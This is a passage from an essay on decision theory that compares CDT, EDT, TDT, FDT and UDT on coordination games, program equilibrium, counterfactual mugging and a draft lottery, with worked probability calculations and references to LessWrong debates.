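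Some game theorists would say that this changes the game. If the gunners cannot act differently from each other, two of the four cells in the table are impossible, and nobody disputes that 0.7 is better than 0.3. But nothing physically prevents Ames from running while Bell stays. Those two cells are impossible only if the gunners reason identically and make no mistakes, and the argument for staying does not require an assumption that strong.

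EDT also tells Ames to stay, because his staying would be evidence that Bell will stay. EDT and FDT differ when the gunners' choices match for some reason other than similar reasoning. Suppose that Ames and Bell reason quite differently but have drunk from the same well, and that a parasite in the water makes men panic. If Ames runs, that is evidence that both have the parasite and that Bell will run. EDT counts this against running. FDT does not, because a different decision by Ames would not change the water they drank. FDT does count what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, which two systems have when they compute the same function. The colours of two calculators that both happen to be pink do not depend on each other in this way.

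### How close the match has to be

Bell does not have to be a perfect copy. Suppose that he makes the same choice as Ames with probability *r*, whichever choice Ames makes, and that the match comes entirely from shared reasoning. Ames's chances are then:

Stay: 0.7*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*) = 0.1 + 0.6*r*

Run: 0.3*r* + 0.9(1 − *r*) = 0.9 − 0.6*r*

Staying is better when 1.2*r* > 0.8, or when *r* is more than two thirds. At *r* = 0.9, staying gives Ames 0.64 and running gives him 0.36. At *r* = 0.5, when Bell's choice is independent of Ames's, staying gives Ames 0.4 and running gives him 0.6.

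*r* is not the proportion of cases in which two soldiers do the same thing. If each runs 99% of the time for reasons of his own, they will match in about 98% of cases, but neither influences the other, and FDT tells both to run. In the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky treated the claim that everyone would obviously defect as evidence that people's decisions are highly correlated. Wei Dai replied that if nobody smokes and nobody gets cancer, that does not show a correlation between smoking and cancer.

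A second calculation separates shared reasoning from coincidence. Let *s* be the chance that Bell's decision comes from the same computation as Ames's. Otherwise Bell stays with some probability *p* that does not depend on Ames at all. Ames's chances are:

Stay: 0.7*s* + (1 − *s*)(0.1 + 0.6*p*)

Run: 0.3*s* + (1 − *s*)(0.3 + 0.6*p*)

Staying is better by 0.4*s* − 0.2(1 − *s*), or 0.6*s* − 0.2, which is positive when *s* is more than one third, whatever the value of *p*. This agrees with the first result, because if Bell matches Ames by chance half the time when they are not running the same computation, an *s* of one third gives an *r* of two thirds. So Ames can have reason to stay even if Bell is more likely than not, in Ames's view, to be reasoning independently.

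Ames also has to know about the similarity. Two copies who each believe the other is a stranger will both put *s* near zero and run, although both would have survived more often by staying. If Ames knows that they are copies and Bell does not, they give the function different inputs, so their answers can differ, and Ames may stay alone with a 0.1 chance of surviving. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* says that before TDT can recommend cooperation, the agent must prove, or at least think it probable, that the other player's decision has the same form as her own. Piper makes a similar point about the ordinary dilemma, where two people may both see that real rationality means sacrificing self-interest and still refuse because neither trusts that the other has seen it too.

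Meeting the threshold also does not protect Ames from people who reason differently. Suppose that nine gunners in ten use FDT, the tenth always runs, and nobody can tell them apart. For an FDT gunner *s* is 0.9, so he stays and has a 0.64 chance of surviving. The gunner who always runs has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. An FDT gunner cannot get this chance by deciding to run, because the others who reason as he does would run too and his chance would fall to 0.3. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* imagined a child born with a mutation for CDT into a large population of TDT agents, and asked what would keep such mutants rare. If FDT gunners could identify the runner, they would run when paired with him. If they could not, selection would favour runners until FDT gunners became rare enough for *s* to fall below one third.

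### What counts as the same computation

All of this assumes that Ames can say what it would mean for Bell to run the same computation. This is clear for exact copies, but most soldiers who have trained together are alike in some ways and different in others. Whether they count as running the same computation then depends on how finely one describes them, and the theory has no rule for choosing a description. If Ames describes both men only as people who "weigh the risks and choose", he might put *r* at 0.9 and stay. If he adds that he has children and that Bell has a horror of capture, he might put *r* at 0.5 and run.

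Two early readers of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* raised this problem. Gary Drescher, who had written on Newcomb's Problem, suspected that the theory assumed the answer it was supposed to derive. TDT stipulates that when an agent imagines choosing differently, the other instances of her computation change too, and Drescher thought this was harder to justify for programs that are only roughly similar. Dai asked how anyone could calculate the correlation between two agents who are neither identical nor easily proved equivalent, when nobody knew how to assign a probability to an unproved mathematical statement.

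The philosopher William MacAskill took the objection further in 2019, arguing that there may be no fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagined a foreign calculator whose answers have a minus sign exactly when ours don't. It may be computing the negative of each sum, or the same sum in a notation where a minus sign marks positive numbers.

The best reply is that Ames does not need to settle this. However we describe the foreign calculator, anyone who understands both machines can tell from one display what answer the other gives. Ames likewise needs to know how Bell's behaviour would vary with what Ames concludes, and he can ask that without deciding whether they have "the same" mind. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people already reason this way, with some success, when they notice that somebody is predicting them and consider how their choices bear on the prediction.

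A further difficulty is that if Ames's decision function outputs "stay" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity. When he asks what would have happened if it had output "run", he is supposing something impossible, like 123 times 456 having a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem, not a philosophical one. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though its being false may well be logically impossible.

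CDT also relies on assumptions, because somebody has to supply the causal diagram, but the computer scientist Judea Pearl has explained how to find causal structure by observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Ames therefore learns from the reply the right question to ask about Bell, but no method for answering it. If Bell is a copy, *s* is 1 and Ames should stay. If Bell is a comrade from the same regiment, then under FDT Ames should stay if *s* is above one third, but he has to guess whether it is.

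### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can sometimes avoid the guesswork by reading each other's code. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program to play for her, and each program can read the text of the other. Suppose that Ames and Bell both submit this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, stay. Otherwise, run.*

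The texts are identical, so both programs output "stay" and each man has a chance of 0.7. If Ames submitted anything else, Bell's program would output "run", and Ames would get 0.3 at best. Neither can gain by changing his program alone, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium, even though the gunners are selfish and play only once.

Comparing texts is fragile, since two programs that differ by a single space will both run away. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász, Yudkowsky and others, presents a program called FairBot that instead searches for a proof that the other program will stay when it faces FairBot. If FairBot finds a proof, it stays, and otherwise it runs away.

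This looks circular when two FairBots meet, since each needs to find a proof that the other will stay. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves the circularity. Let S be the statement that both programs stay. If S had a proof, each program would find it and stay, so S would be true. The formal system in which the programs search can itself prove that if S is provable, then S is true. Löb's theorem says that any such system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. A proof of S therefore exists, and if the programs search long enough, each finds it and both stay.

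Two FairBots can have quite different source code and still cooperate. A program that always runs cannot exploit FairBot, because no sound proof system will prove that such a program stays. But FairBot also stays when it meets a program that always stays, although running would raise its chance from 0.7 to 0.9. Bárász and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which stays only if it can also prove that the other program would run when paired with a program that always runs. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and runs when it meets a program that always stays.

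Players who can read each other's code don't need to know beforehand that they are similar. In the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai thought that the ability to prove one's source code would be a much more powerful basis for cooperation than hoping that the other side reasons alike. Gunners lack that ability and must still judge each other by training, acquaintance and past conduct.

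### Do such agents reach Pareto optima?

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky made the broader claim that groups of superrational agents will always reach at least a Pareto optimum, because they have strong motives to get there and TDT lets them coordinate wherever such motives exist. In the gunners' table, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rules out only the outcome in which both men run.

Programs that read each other do not support the claim as it stands. If both gunners submit "always run", neither can gain by switching to another program, so this is also an equilibrium, in which each gets 0.3. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least the amount the other cannot prevent her from getting. For the gunners that minimum is 0.3, so his theorem allows the worst symmetrical outcome as well as the best.

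It also allows lopsided equilibria. Suppose Ames submits a program that makes him run half the time, and Bell submits one that makes him always stay. Each program makes its owner run for certain if the other program's text doesn't match the text it specifies. Ames then has a chance of 0.8 and Bell has 0.4. Bell cannot improve on this, because any other program would bring him 0.3 at most. By symmetry, there is another equilibrium in which Bell has 0.8 and Ames has 0.4, and both equilibria are Pareto optima. But if each man aims for the optimum he prefers and submits the program that favours himself, neither program's text matches what the other specifies, so both men run and each gets 0.3.

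Yudkowsky could answer that TDT agents would not settle for 0.3. He pictured them starting from mutual defection and looking for ways to make their choices depend on each other, since all would gain. Dai asked how they would do it. Agents might all arrive at the same obvious decision theory, but they could still differ in their priors, intuitions and aims. Each might instead deliberately make her move conditional on the other's, but this is hard if neither knows the other's code. Yudkowsky called these reasonable worries and said he had no general solution.

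One of Dai's examples shows how greater computing power can prevent cooperation. Two similar agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, and the second has enough computing power to simulate the first completely. After doing so, she knows the first agent's move for certain. That move no longer depends on her own choice, so she defects. The first agent foresees this and defects too. Dai was not sure his own theory would always lead to this result, but he could not rule it out. Yudkowsky found such results hard to accept because he thinks more knowledge or computing power should never harm a rational agent.

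Even exact copies can miss a Pareto optimum if it requires them to act differently. Suppose one gunner should hold the position while the other carries a warning to the rear. Each has a chance of 0.9 if they divide the tasks and 0.3 if both do the same one. Copies with identical information will reach the same conclusion, so the best they can do by themselves is toss separate coins. They then divide the tasks half the time, which gives each a chance of 0.6. To get 0.9, they need something that distinguishes them, such as a difference in rank or a draw that both can see.

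### Submitting a program is a commitment

In the results about programs, selfish agents can cooperate in a single round, but they bind themselves when they submit their programs. Bell's program reads the text that Ames sent, and Ames cannot intervene afterwards in how his own program runs. His choice of program settles his later act, just as a self-modification would, and it also affects what Bell's program does.

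If Ames expects Bell to submit the program that compares texts, submitting the same program causes Bell's to stay, so a CDT agent would submit it as readily as an FDT agent. Dai noted that when the other side can see the code you submit, submitting it has the same consequences under CDT and TDT. The cooperation therefore doesn't support either theory over the other. Only the gunner who deliberates under fire, without having submitted or rewritten anything, does something that CDT would not recommend.

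Dai used this point to argue that TDT is not reflectively consistent. In his example, somebody draws two programs out of three to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. You submitted one of the three, and the other two follow TDT. Each TDT program has the code of all three but no information about which one it is facing. The players get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing.

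Suppose you submit a CDT program, which always defects. Each of the two TDT programs is equally likely to face the other or yours. If it cooperates, so does its twin, and its expected payoff is 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5. If it defects, so does its twin, and it gets 1. So it cooperates, and your program gets 6 whenever it plays. If you had submitted a TDT program, all three would have cooperated and yours would have got 5. A TDT agent who had to choose a program would therefore choose one that doesn't follow TDT, and if she had to play in person for high enough stakes, she would rewrite herself first.

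Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed reflective consistency only for decision-determined problems. In Dai's example, payoffs also depend on how the agent's decision responds to the others' decisions, so two algorithms can face different payoffs for the same move. He also questioned whether the TDT programs would keep cooperating. If they predicted that people would submit CDT programs to exploit them, they might defect whenever they detected one, which would remove the reason for submitting it. Dai answered that a TDT agent could resolve to submit the CDT program anyway, to deter the TDT programs from defecting. The outcome then depends on whose resolution comes first in the order of reasoning, and Yudkowsky agreed that his theory had no account of that order.

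## Counterfactual mugging: paying after a fair draw is lost

Ames must decide whether to stay at his mortar without knowing what Bell will do, but Parfit's hitchhiker, the man dying in the desert who cannot lie convincingly, already knows he has been rescued when he decides whether to pay his driver. Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with larger figures. A driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot make him pay once they arrive, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

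In the city he is safe whether he pays or not. Under CDT, he should again keep the money. He should also keep it under EDT, because his safety is already given and learning that he was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. Suppose the driver judges honest and dishonest men equally well. A man who would pay then has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and a man who would refuse has one of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

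Under FDT, he should pay. He imagines his decision function outputting "refuse" and concludes that the driver would have foreseen it and left him behind. According to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, TDT also handles this case correctly.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hitchhiker with an agent in Drescher's version of Newcomb's Problem, where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The two problems have the same structure, yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the stories affect people's intuitions. Death in the desert is vivid, and refusing to pay the driver betrays someone who saved your life.

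In both stories, an agent who pays also benefits. The hitchhiker is alive, and the agent with the transparent boxes leaves with a million dollars. In a harder case, the agent pays and gets nothing in return.

### Nesov's coin

Vladimir Nesov described the case in 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Omega, a reliable predictor who never lies, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. Her answer will have no other consequences.

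Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

while being someone who would refuse is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs her $100 and refusing costs her nothing.

Omega does not have to be a perfect predictor. If it predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability *q*, then before the draw the expected value of being a payer is 0.5 × ($10,000*q* − $100), and the expected value of being a refuser is 0.5 × $10,000(1 − *q*). Being a payer has the higher expected value whenever *q* is above 50.5%.

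Nesov rules out several ordinary reasons to pay. She first hears of the game after the toss, so she could not have signed a contract beforehand to lose $1,000 if she refused. She will never meet Omega again, so she cannot pay in the hope of winning next time. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so practically nobody anywhere receives the $10,000. If the coin were truly random, then on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics it might land heads in another branch of reality, where another version of her would collect the money. Someone who cared about that other person could have an ordinary reason to pay.

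*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that has the same structure without a supernatural predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it. She then loses *p*² dollars, where *p* is the probability her opponent assigns to her card being high. If the card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, an opponent who understands her will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card. Her average loss is then $0.50. If she never shows a card, her opponent's probability stays at one half and she loses $0.25 every time. So when Alice hides a low card, she gives up $0.25 to reduce what she would have lost if she had drawn a high one.

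### How UDT reaches its answer

The predictions in these cases are about what an agent would do in a situation that may never arise. UDT handles them by choosing a policy in three steps.

First, the agent lists her policies. In Nesov's case only one observation calls for a response, so she has two policies, "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked". Next, she scores each policy using her prior, meaning the probabilities she had, or would have had, before taking the observation into account. Her prior gives tails a probability of one half, so the scores are $4,950 and $0. Finally, she takes the action that the higher-scoring policy prescribes for her situation. She has been asked, so she pays.

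In the notation used for the other theories, with *π* for a policy, the rule is:

UDT: choose the policy *π* with the highest Σ P(*o* | *π*) × U(*o*), then perform *π*(*x*)

CDT and EDT condition their probabilities on the observation *x*, while UDT uses *x* only to determine which action the chosen policy prescribes. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent needs to both evaluate policies instead of acts and use prior probabilities instead of updated ones. An agent who ranked policies but first set the probability of tails to 1 would score "pay if asked" at −$100 and refuse.

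This formula is for UDT 1.1, but UDT 1.0, which Dai set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), gives the same answer here. He treats the world as a computer program that calls the agent's decision algorithm at certain points. The agent chooses an output by working out what would happen everywhere the program uses it, including inside Omega's prediction. Dai gives the agent $100 to start with. If she would pay, she ends with nothing after losing the toss and $10,100 after winning it, an average of $5,050. If she would refuse, she has $100 either way, which is again $4,950 less than the average from paying.

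An updateless agent still learns from experience in the ordinary sense. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls without replacement from an urn holding five red and five white, and an agent scores points for accurate forecasts. The policy with the best average score gives red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and, if that ball is red, 4/9 on the second, as someone who updated would. Updating and UDT lead to different acts when what an agent would do after one observation affects her payoff after another.

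### Which theories pay

The theories answer as follows when the agent already knows that she is safe or that she has lost the toss.

| | Hitchhiker in the city | Nesov's coin after tails |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Refuse | Refuse |
| **EDT** | Refuse | Refuse |
| **TDT** | Pay | Refuse, on the most likely reading |
| **FDT** | Pay | Pay, according to its formula |
| **UDT** | Pay | Pay |

Accounts disagree about what TDT does here. Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* says that a TDT agent does what she would have committed herself to do given everything she has observed, and therefore refuses. She already knows which way the coin fell when Omega asks. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says that TDT's answer "seems undefined". The best evidence comes from Yudkowsky. In July 2009 he discussed a version in which Omega asks for $1,000 and the agent has missed out on a million.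 He thought paying was obviously the only reflectively consistent answer, but admitted he had no general theory that produced it.

A hitchhiker who follows TDT can decide to pay because his rescue depends on that decision. In counterfactual mugging, the coin doesn't depend on anyone's computation, so it still shows tails whatever decision a TDT agent imagines making, and Omega doesn't give her $10,000 on tails.

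Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss Nesov's case in their paper on FDT, but their formula implies an answer. Because FDT treats observations as inputs to the decision function, it does not raise the probability of tails to 1 after the agent sees tails. An FDT agent whose model gives each side of the coin a probability of one half should therefore pay. MacDermott and colleagues accordingly class FDT as updateless. They also describe a variant that does update, and it takes both boxes when the boxes are transparent. By the same reasoning, it would refuse to pay Omega.

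Their classification suggests that paying Omega has little to do with the dispute between causal and evidential theorists. Updateless CDT and updateless EDT both take one box in the transparent Newcomb problem, although updateless CDT still defects against a twin. Either will pay Omega if the prediction depends on the agent's policy.

Even CDT and EDT agents may pay if they are unsure whether they are real or simulated. Omega might make its prediction by simulating the agent, and the simulation would have the same experience of being asked. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT can then reach the same conclusion as UDT. Suppose the agent cares only about what the real person receives, and gives probability *s* to being the simulation. Paying wins the real person $10,000 if the agent is the simulation and costs $100 if she is not, so she should pay if *s* is above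 1 in 101. This argument differs from UDT's because here paying has an ordinary effect on someone who may well exist.

### The argument from what she would have wanted

The main argument for paying is that an agent who would refuse has nothing to gain from the game, and she would wish to be someone who pays if she heard it described before the toss. By the standard of reflective consistency, this counts against the theory that tells her to refuse. A commenter on Nesov's post argues that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does something in certain circumstances had better do it when those circumstances arise.

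How long a refuser wants to commit herself to paying depends on her decision theory. As in Newcomb's Problem, a CDT agent would commit only before the predictor examined her. According to LessWrong, an EDT agent would still commit after the examination, provided she regarded her decision as evidence about the prediction, but not once she knew that the coin had come up tails.

Nesov's agent learns of the game too late for any of this. By the standards of CDT or EDT, she does not want to be someone who pays after this toss. If she could modify herself, she would become someone who pays in future games but keeps her $100 today. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this kind of inconsistency over time, but they report that some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept it as rational.

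Under UDT, she acts as if she had already made every commitment she would have wanted to make, including those she never thought of. The argument for this is that it brings the same results as real commitments would, as MacDermott and colleagues observe of the transparent boxes. Suppose that a thousand people each meet Omega once, and half of them win the toss. If all of them are payers, 500 gain $10,000 each and 500 lose $100 each, for a total gain of $4.95 million. A thousand refusers gain nothing. But each of the 500 losers among the payers would have been $100 richer if she had refused when asked. Any single loser of a bet would likewise be better off refusing, including a soldier whose number comes up in a draft and who stands to lose more than money.

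Repeating the game would solve this, because nearly every payer comes out ahead over many tosses. Yudkowsky's own argument was about an agent who expects to meet many such problems. According to the LessWrong Wiki, even CDT seems to recommend paying if the game recurs, because paying now makes a later win more likely. If the game is played only once, a defender of paying has to persuade someone who has already lost, and won't play again, that the average payoff is a reason for her to pay.

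### When the coin is a mathematical fact

Nesov's coin was always going to land tails, but nobody could have known that beforehand. Suppose Omega instead uses the ten-thousandth decimal digit of pi. It asks for $100 if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, it gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid the $100 had the digit been odd. The agent looks up the digit and finds, say, that it is odd.

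Someone who has not calculated the digit might reasonably give each result a probability of one half, which makes being a payer worth $4,950. But standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so a prior that follows it gives "odd" a probability of 1 even before anyone has calculated the digit, which makes being a payer worth −$100. The formula for UDT uses the prior but doesn't specify how much mathematics the prior should already contain.

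She cannot solve the problem by forgetting all her mathematics, because she needs some of it to calculate which policy is best. She also seems to need a limit on how much she forgets, because few people would think she owed Omega anything if it announced that it would have paid her $10,000 had seven been even. There is no obvious cutoff between the parity of seven and the ten-thousandth digit of pi. The digit was never undecided, so it has no equivalent of the time before a coin toss.

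Dai's algorithm relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate what would follow from each output, and he acknowledged that handling mathematical uncertainty was an open problem. According to LessWrong's account of UDT, last revised in January 2025, nobody has yet properly formalised it.

### Whose prior, and from when

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another post from 2009, asks where the calculation's prior of one half for each side comes from, even when the coin is ordinary. The agent first learns that a fair coin was involved in the same speech in which Omega tells her it came up tails, so she never knew the rules while giving tails a probability of one half. To reach $4,950, she has to imagine an earlier self who has heard the rules but not the result.

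Her actual earlier self might have worried about other strange beings. A commenter under Nesov's post invents "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Let *p* be the probability, before any encounter, that the agent will meet No-mega, and 1 − *p* the probability that she will meet Omega. Then:

Being a payer: (1 − *p*) × $4,950

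Being a refuser: *p* × $10,000

Being a payer is better only if *p* is below about 33%. If the two encounters are equally likely, payers can expect $2,475 and refusers $5,000, so an updateless agent should refuse Omega.

Several people in the discussion replied that Omega has turned up and No-mega has not, but another objected that UDT does not allow this reply because it updates on Omega's arrival. A better answer is that a third being could just as easily reward the people No-mega snubs. If the prior gives such beings equal weight, the two roughly cancel out and Omega's own offer decides the matter. An agent whose prior favoured No-mega would keep her $100 even with Omega standing in front of her, and UDT would give her no reason to reconsider.

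According to *Embedded Agency*, UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. For a machine, the earlier point of view could perhaps be that of whoever built it. A commenter on Dai's post proposes the rule "do what my creator would want me to do", and imagines the creator filling in a huge table with the best response to every input. A creator who had not yet heard the result of the toss would write "give $100". People have no such creator to consult, and a person's prior would depend on which moment in her life she chose. She could go back to the minute before the toss, to her twentieth birthday, or to an idealised state of knowing nothing, and the further back she goes, the less her prior reflects what she has since learned about the world.

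The argument about UDT continues on LessWrong, in posts such as Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (February 2024), Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024), Cole Wyeth's *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (July 2025) and Demski's *Coherent Care* (February 2026).

### Money for someone who does not exist

Many people would refuse to pay Omega whatever the prior, because the only person who gains from paying is a version of the agent who won the toss, and that version doesn't exist. A LessWrong summary notes that the community's slogan, "Rationalists Should Win", could be a reason to keep the money. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), calls FDT's advice "insane" in the transparent boxes case, where the agent gives up $1,000 that she can see. Her defenders can at least reply that agents who reason as she does nearly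 always find a million in the other box, but the loser of Nesov's toss gets nothing for paying.

One reply is to change the game so that the payer does gain. Suppose that Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on the other result. A payer ends up $9,900 richer every time, and a refuser gets nothing. So in some games, agents who consider what they would have done if the coin had landed the other way are certain to do better. But a critic can accept this and still refuse to pay in Nesov's original game. In the changed game, the agent reasons after tails in almost the same way as she would have after heads, so if she pays, Omega has probably predicted that she would have paid on heads too. The $10,000 then goes to her, which gives her a reason to pay even if she doesn't care about anyone who does not exist.

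Others appeal to everyday fairness. In an example from the discussion under Nesov's post, a company is selling the last two tickets in a draw at $100 each, and one of the two will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would pay him, and the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But other commenters pointed out that Bob is a friend whose goodwill is worth keeping, and that you may want him to do the same again. Bob also spent $100 of his own, and nothing suggests he would have kept the prize from a friend who wouldn't repay him. We can therefore explain why you should pay Bob without assuming you owe anything to a self who held the winning ticket.

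*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* takes the sense of obligation seriously but moves it out of decision theory. On this view, someone who pays is cooperating with her past self, and the recommendations stay the same but seem less absurd. This fits a person who made a plan and now has to keep to it. Nesov's agent made no plan, so the past self she is supposed to cooperate with is partly imaginary too.

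The strength of these intuitions depends on the stakes. One commenter replaced the $100 with a demand to murder fifteen people, where on heads Omega would have explained how to build a safe artificial intelligence. Another replied that he would do it if he trusted Omega, and a third said that anyone who seemed to be facing such a choice was more likely to have gone mad. UDT sets no upper limit on what the agent should give up. With a fair coin and a perfect predictor, she should give up anything she values less than what she would have received on heads. If Omega would have saved two children on heads, each of whose lives mattered to her as much as her own, and it asks for her life on tails, then under UDT she should die, even though the coin has already landed tails and her death will save neither child.

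## The draft lottery: fighting when selected

A soldier who fights because a lottery selected her protects everyone the lottery passed over. If she cares about those people, she has a reason to follow through that the loser of Nesov's toss lacks, since nobody benefits when the loser pays Omega. Yudkowsky's claim about the draft is meant to hold even for agents who would all rather stay at home.

Yudkowsky made the claim in *Bayesians vs. Barbarians*, a LessWrong post from April 2009. The post describes a country of rationalists under attack by barbarians who know nothing of probability or decision theory. On one common view of rationality, the rationalists are bound to lose. The barbarians fight willingly because they expect courage to be rewarded in an afterlife. Each rationalist sees that dying in battle would bring her nothing, so she hopes that others will fight. Yudkowsky wrote that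 if rationalists always lost wars, he could not in good conscience recommend rationality to the public.

His answer starts from linked choices. He takes one box in Newcomb's Problem. He also denies that voters wasted their effort when their side won an election by 100,000 votes to 99,998, although none of them could have changed the result alone by staying home. By the same reasoning, he expects agents who share his decision theory, and know that they share it, to coordinate whenever they expect to do better that way. If they all agree that fighting is better than surrender, they will fight.

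Yudkowsky imagines a community of self-modifying AIs that collectively prefer fighting to surrender, though each would rather be a civilian than a soldier. To decide who goes to the front, they hold a lottery that none of them can predict. Before the draw, they all change their code so that any AI the lottery selects will fight in the way that best serves the community, even if that means marching calmly to its death. Yudkowsky adds, "A reflectively consistent decision theory works the same way, only without the self-modification."

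He gave no separate argument for this sentence and had not yet published the theory he had in mind. He joked that his margins were too small to hold the theory's conditions for cooperation.

### What is true by definition

Part of the claim follows from the definition of reflective consistency. A theory is reflectively consistent only if agents who use it would not, by its own standards, want to replace it. So if agents who use such a theory prefer code that makes them fight when selected to code that makes them flee, the code they already have must make them fight.

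The same argument works for any act. If agents would rewrite themselves to dance when the lottery selected them, then a reflectively consistent theory would already recommend dancing. The definition of reflective consistency doesn't show that agents would want to rewrite themselves to fight or to dance, that a reflectively consistent theory exists, or that its advice is rational.

In April 2009 it was unclear whether such a theory existed. Yudkowsky's candidate was TDT. On the most likely reading, though, a TDT agent refuses to pay Omega after losing the toss, and similar reasoning would often let her desert after losing the draw. Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* later that year. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky said that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems with their updateless theory. UDT is the better candidate because an agent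 who chooses her whole policy in advance has no reason to modify herself, as long as only her outward behaviour matters.

Whether reflective consistency makes a theory's advice rational is a separate question. Demski and colleagues suggest treating it as a condition of rationality, because a theory that recommends switching to another is "in some sense inconsistent". That is a reason to reject theories that are not reflectively consistent, but several theories may be. According to Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, UDT and "son of CDT" (the theory that a CDT agent would adopt if she could rewrite herself) both seem to be reflectively consistent, in different ways.

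These two theories can disagree about the draft. Suppose a CDT agent can first edit herself on the morning after the lottery selects her. She may rewrite her code so that she fights in future drafts, if other people will inspect the code and respond to it. But no edit can now improve her prospects in this draft, so under her new code she deserts today. She then has no wish to change her code. A UDT agent in her position may fight and also have no wish to change her code.

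### A lottery with numbers

Yudkowsky doesn't say in his post how bad surrender is or how dangerous the fighting is, and the answer depends on both. The following figures are invented for illustration.

- The community has 1,000 members, and the lottery selects 100 of them.
- A soldier dies with probability 0.9, whether her side wins or loses.
- Living in freedom is worth 1 and death is worth 0. Living under the barbarians is worth *s*, which lies somewhere between.
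- If all 100 fight, they are certain to win. If one deserts, the chance of victory falls by 0.001. If all 100 desert, the barbarians are certain to win.

A simple rule that fits the last point is that *d* desertions cause defeat with probability *d*√*d* / 1,000. One desertion then causes defeat with probability 0.001, twenty-five cause it with probability 0.125, and a hundred make it certain. First, suppose that all the members are selfish, that they all reason alike and that they know this.

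Before the draw, a member has a 90% chance of remaining a civilian and a 10% chance of becoming a soldier. If everyone the lottery selects will fight, her prospects are worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91.

If the lottery then selects her, fighting is worth 0.1. If she alone deserts, she gets 0.999 + 0.001*s*, which is almost 1. If all the selected members desert, she gets *s*.

If the value of surrender is below 0.1, even a soldier with a 90% chance of dying is better off than she would be under the barbarians. Between 0.1 and 0.91, everyone's expected outcome before the draw is better with the draft than with surrender, but the 100 people selected would all be better off if they all fled. Above 0.91, everyone's expected outcome before the draw is better with surrender, so the community should surrender. The table shows what a selected member should do under each theory.

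| | *s* below 0.1 | *s* from 0.1 to 0.91 | *s* above 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Flee | Flee | Flee |
| **EDT** | Fight | Flee | Flee |
| **TDT** | Fight | Flee, on the most likely reading | Flee |
| **FDT** | Fight | Fight, according to its formula | Flee |
| **UDT** | Fight | Fight | Flee |

A CDT agent takes the other soldiers' choices as given. If they fight, she does far better by fleeing. If they flee, fighting alone gives her side a 1.5% chance of victory and will probably kill her. So she flees either way, unless *s* is below about 0.002, in which case she would rather take the 1.5% chance than live under the barbarians.

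When *s* is below 0.1, she should fight according to the other theories, for the same reason Ames stayed at his mortar. All 100 selected members have the same information and reason alike, so either they all fight or they all flee. Fighting is worth 0.1 to each of them, which is more than *s*. This reasoning doesn't require anyone to ignore the result of the draw. Yudkowsky's comparison with voting fits this case well, because a single desertion hardly matters but the selected members are in effect deciding for the whole army.

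Suppose instead that *s* is 0.5. The selected members still decide alike, but this is now a reason to flee, because each would get 0.5 if they all fled and 0.1 if they all fought. EDT therefore recommends fleeing, and TDT most likely does too. UDT recommends fighting because it compares the policies' values before the draw, when "fight if selected" was worth 0.91 and "flee if selected" was worth 0.5. FDT also recommends fighting if its model still assigns a 10% chance to being selected after the agent learns that she has been.

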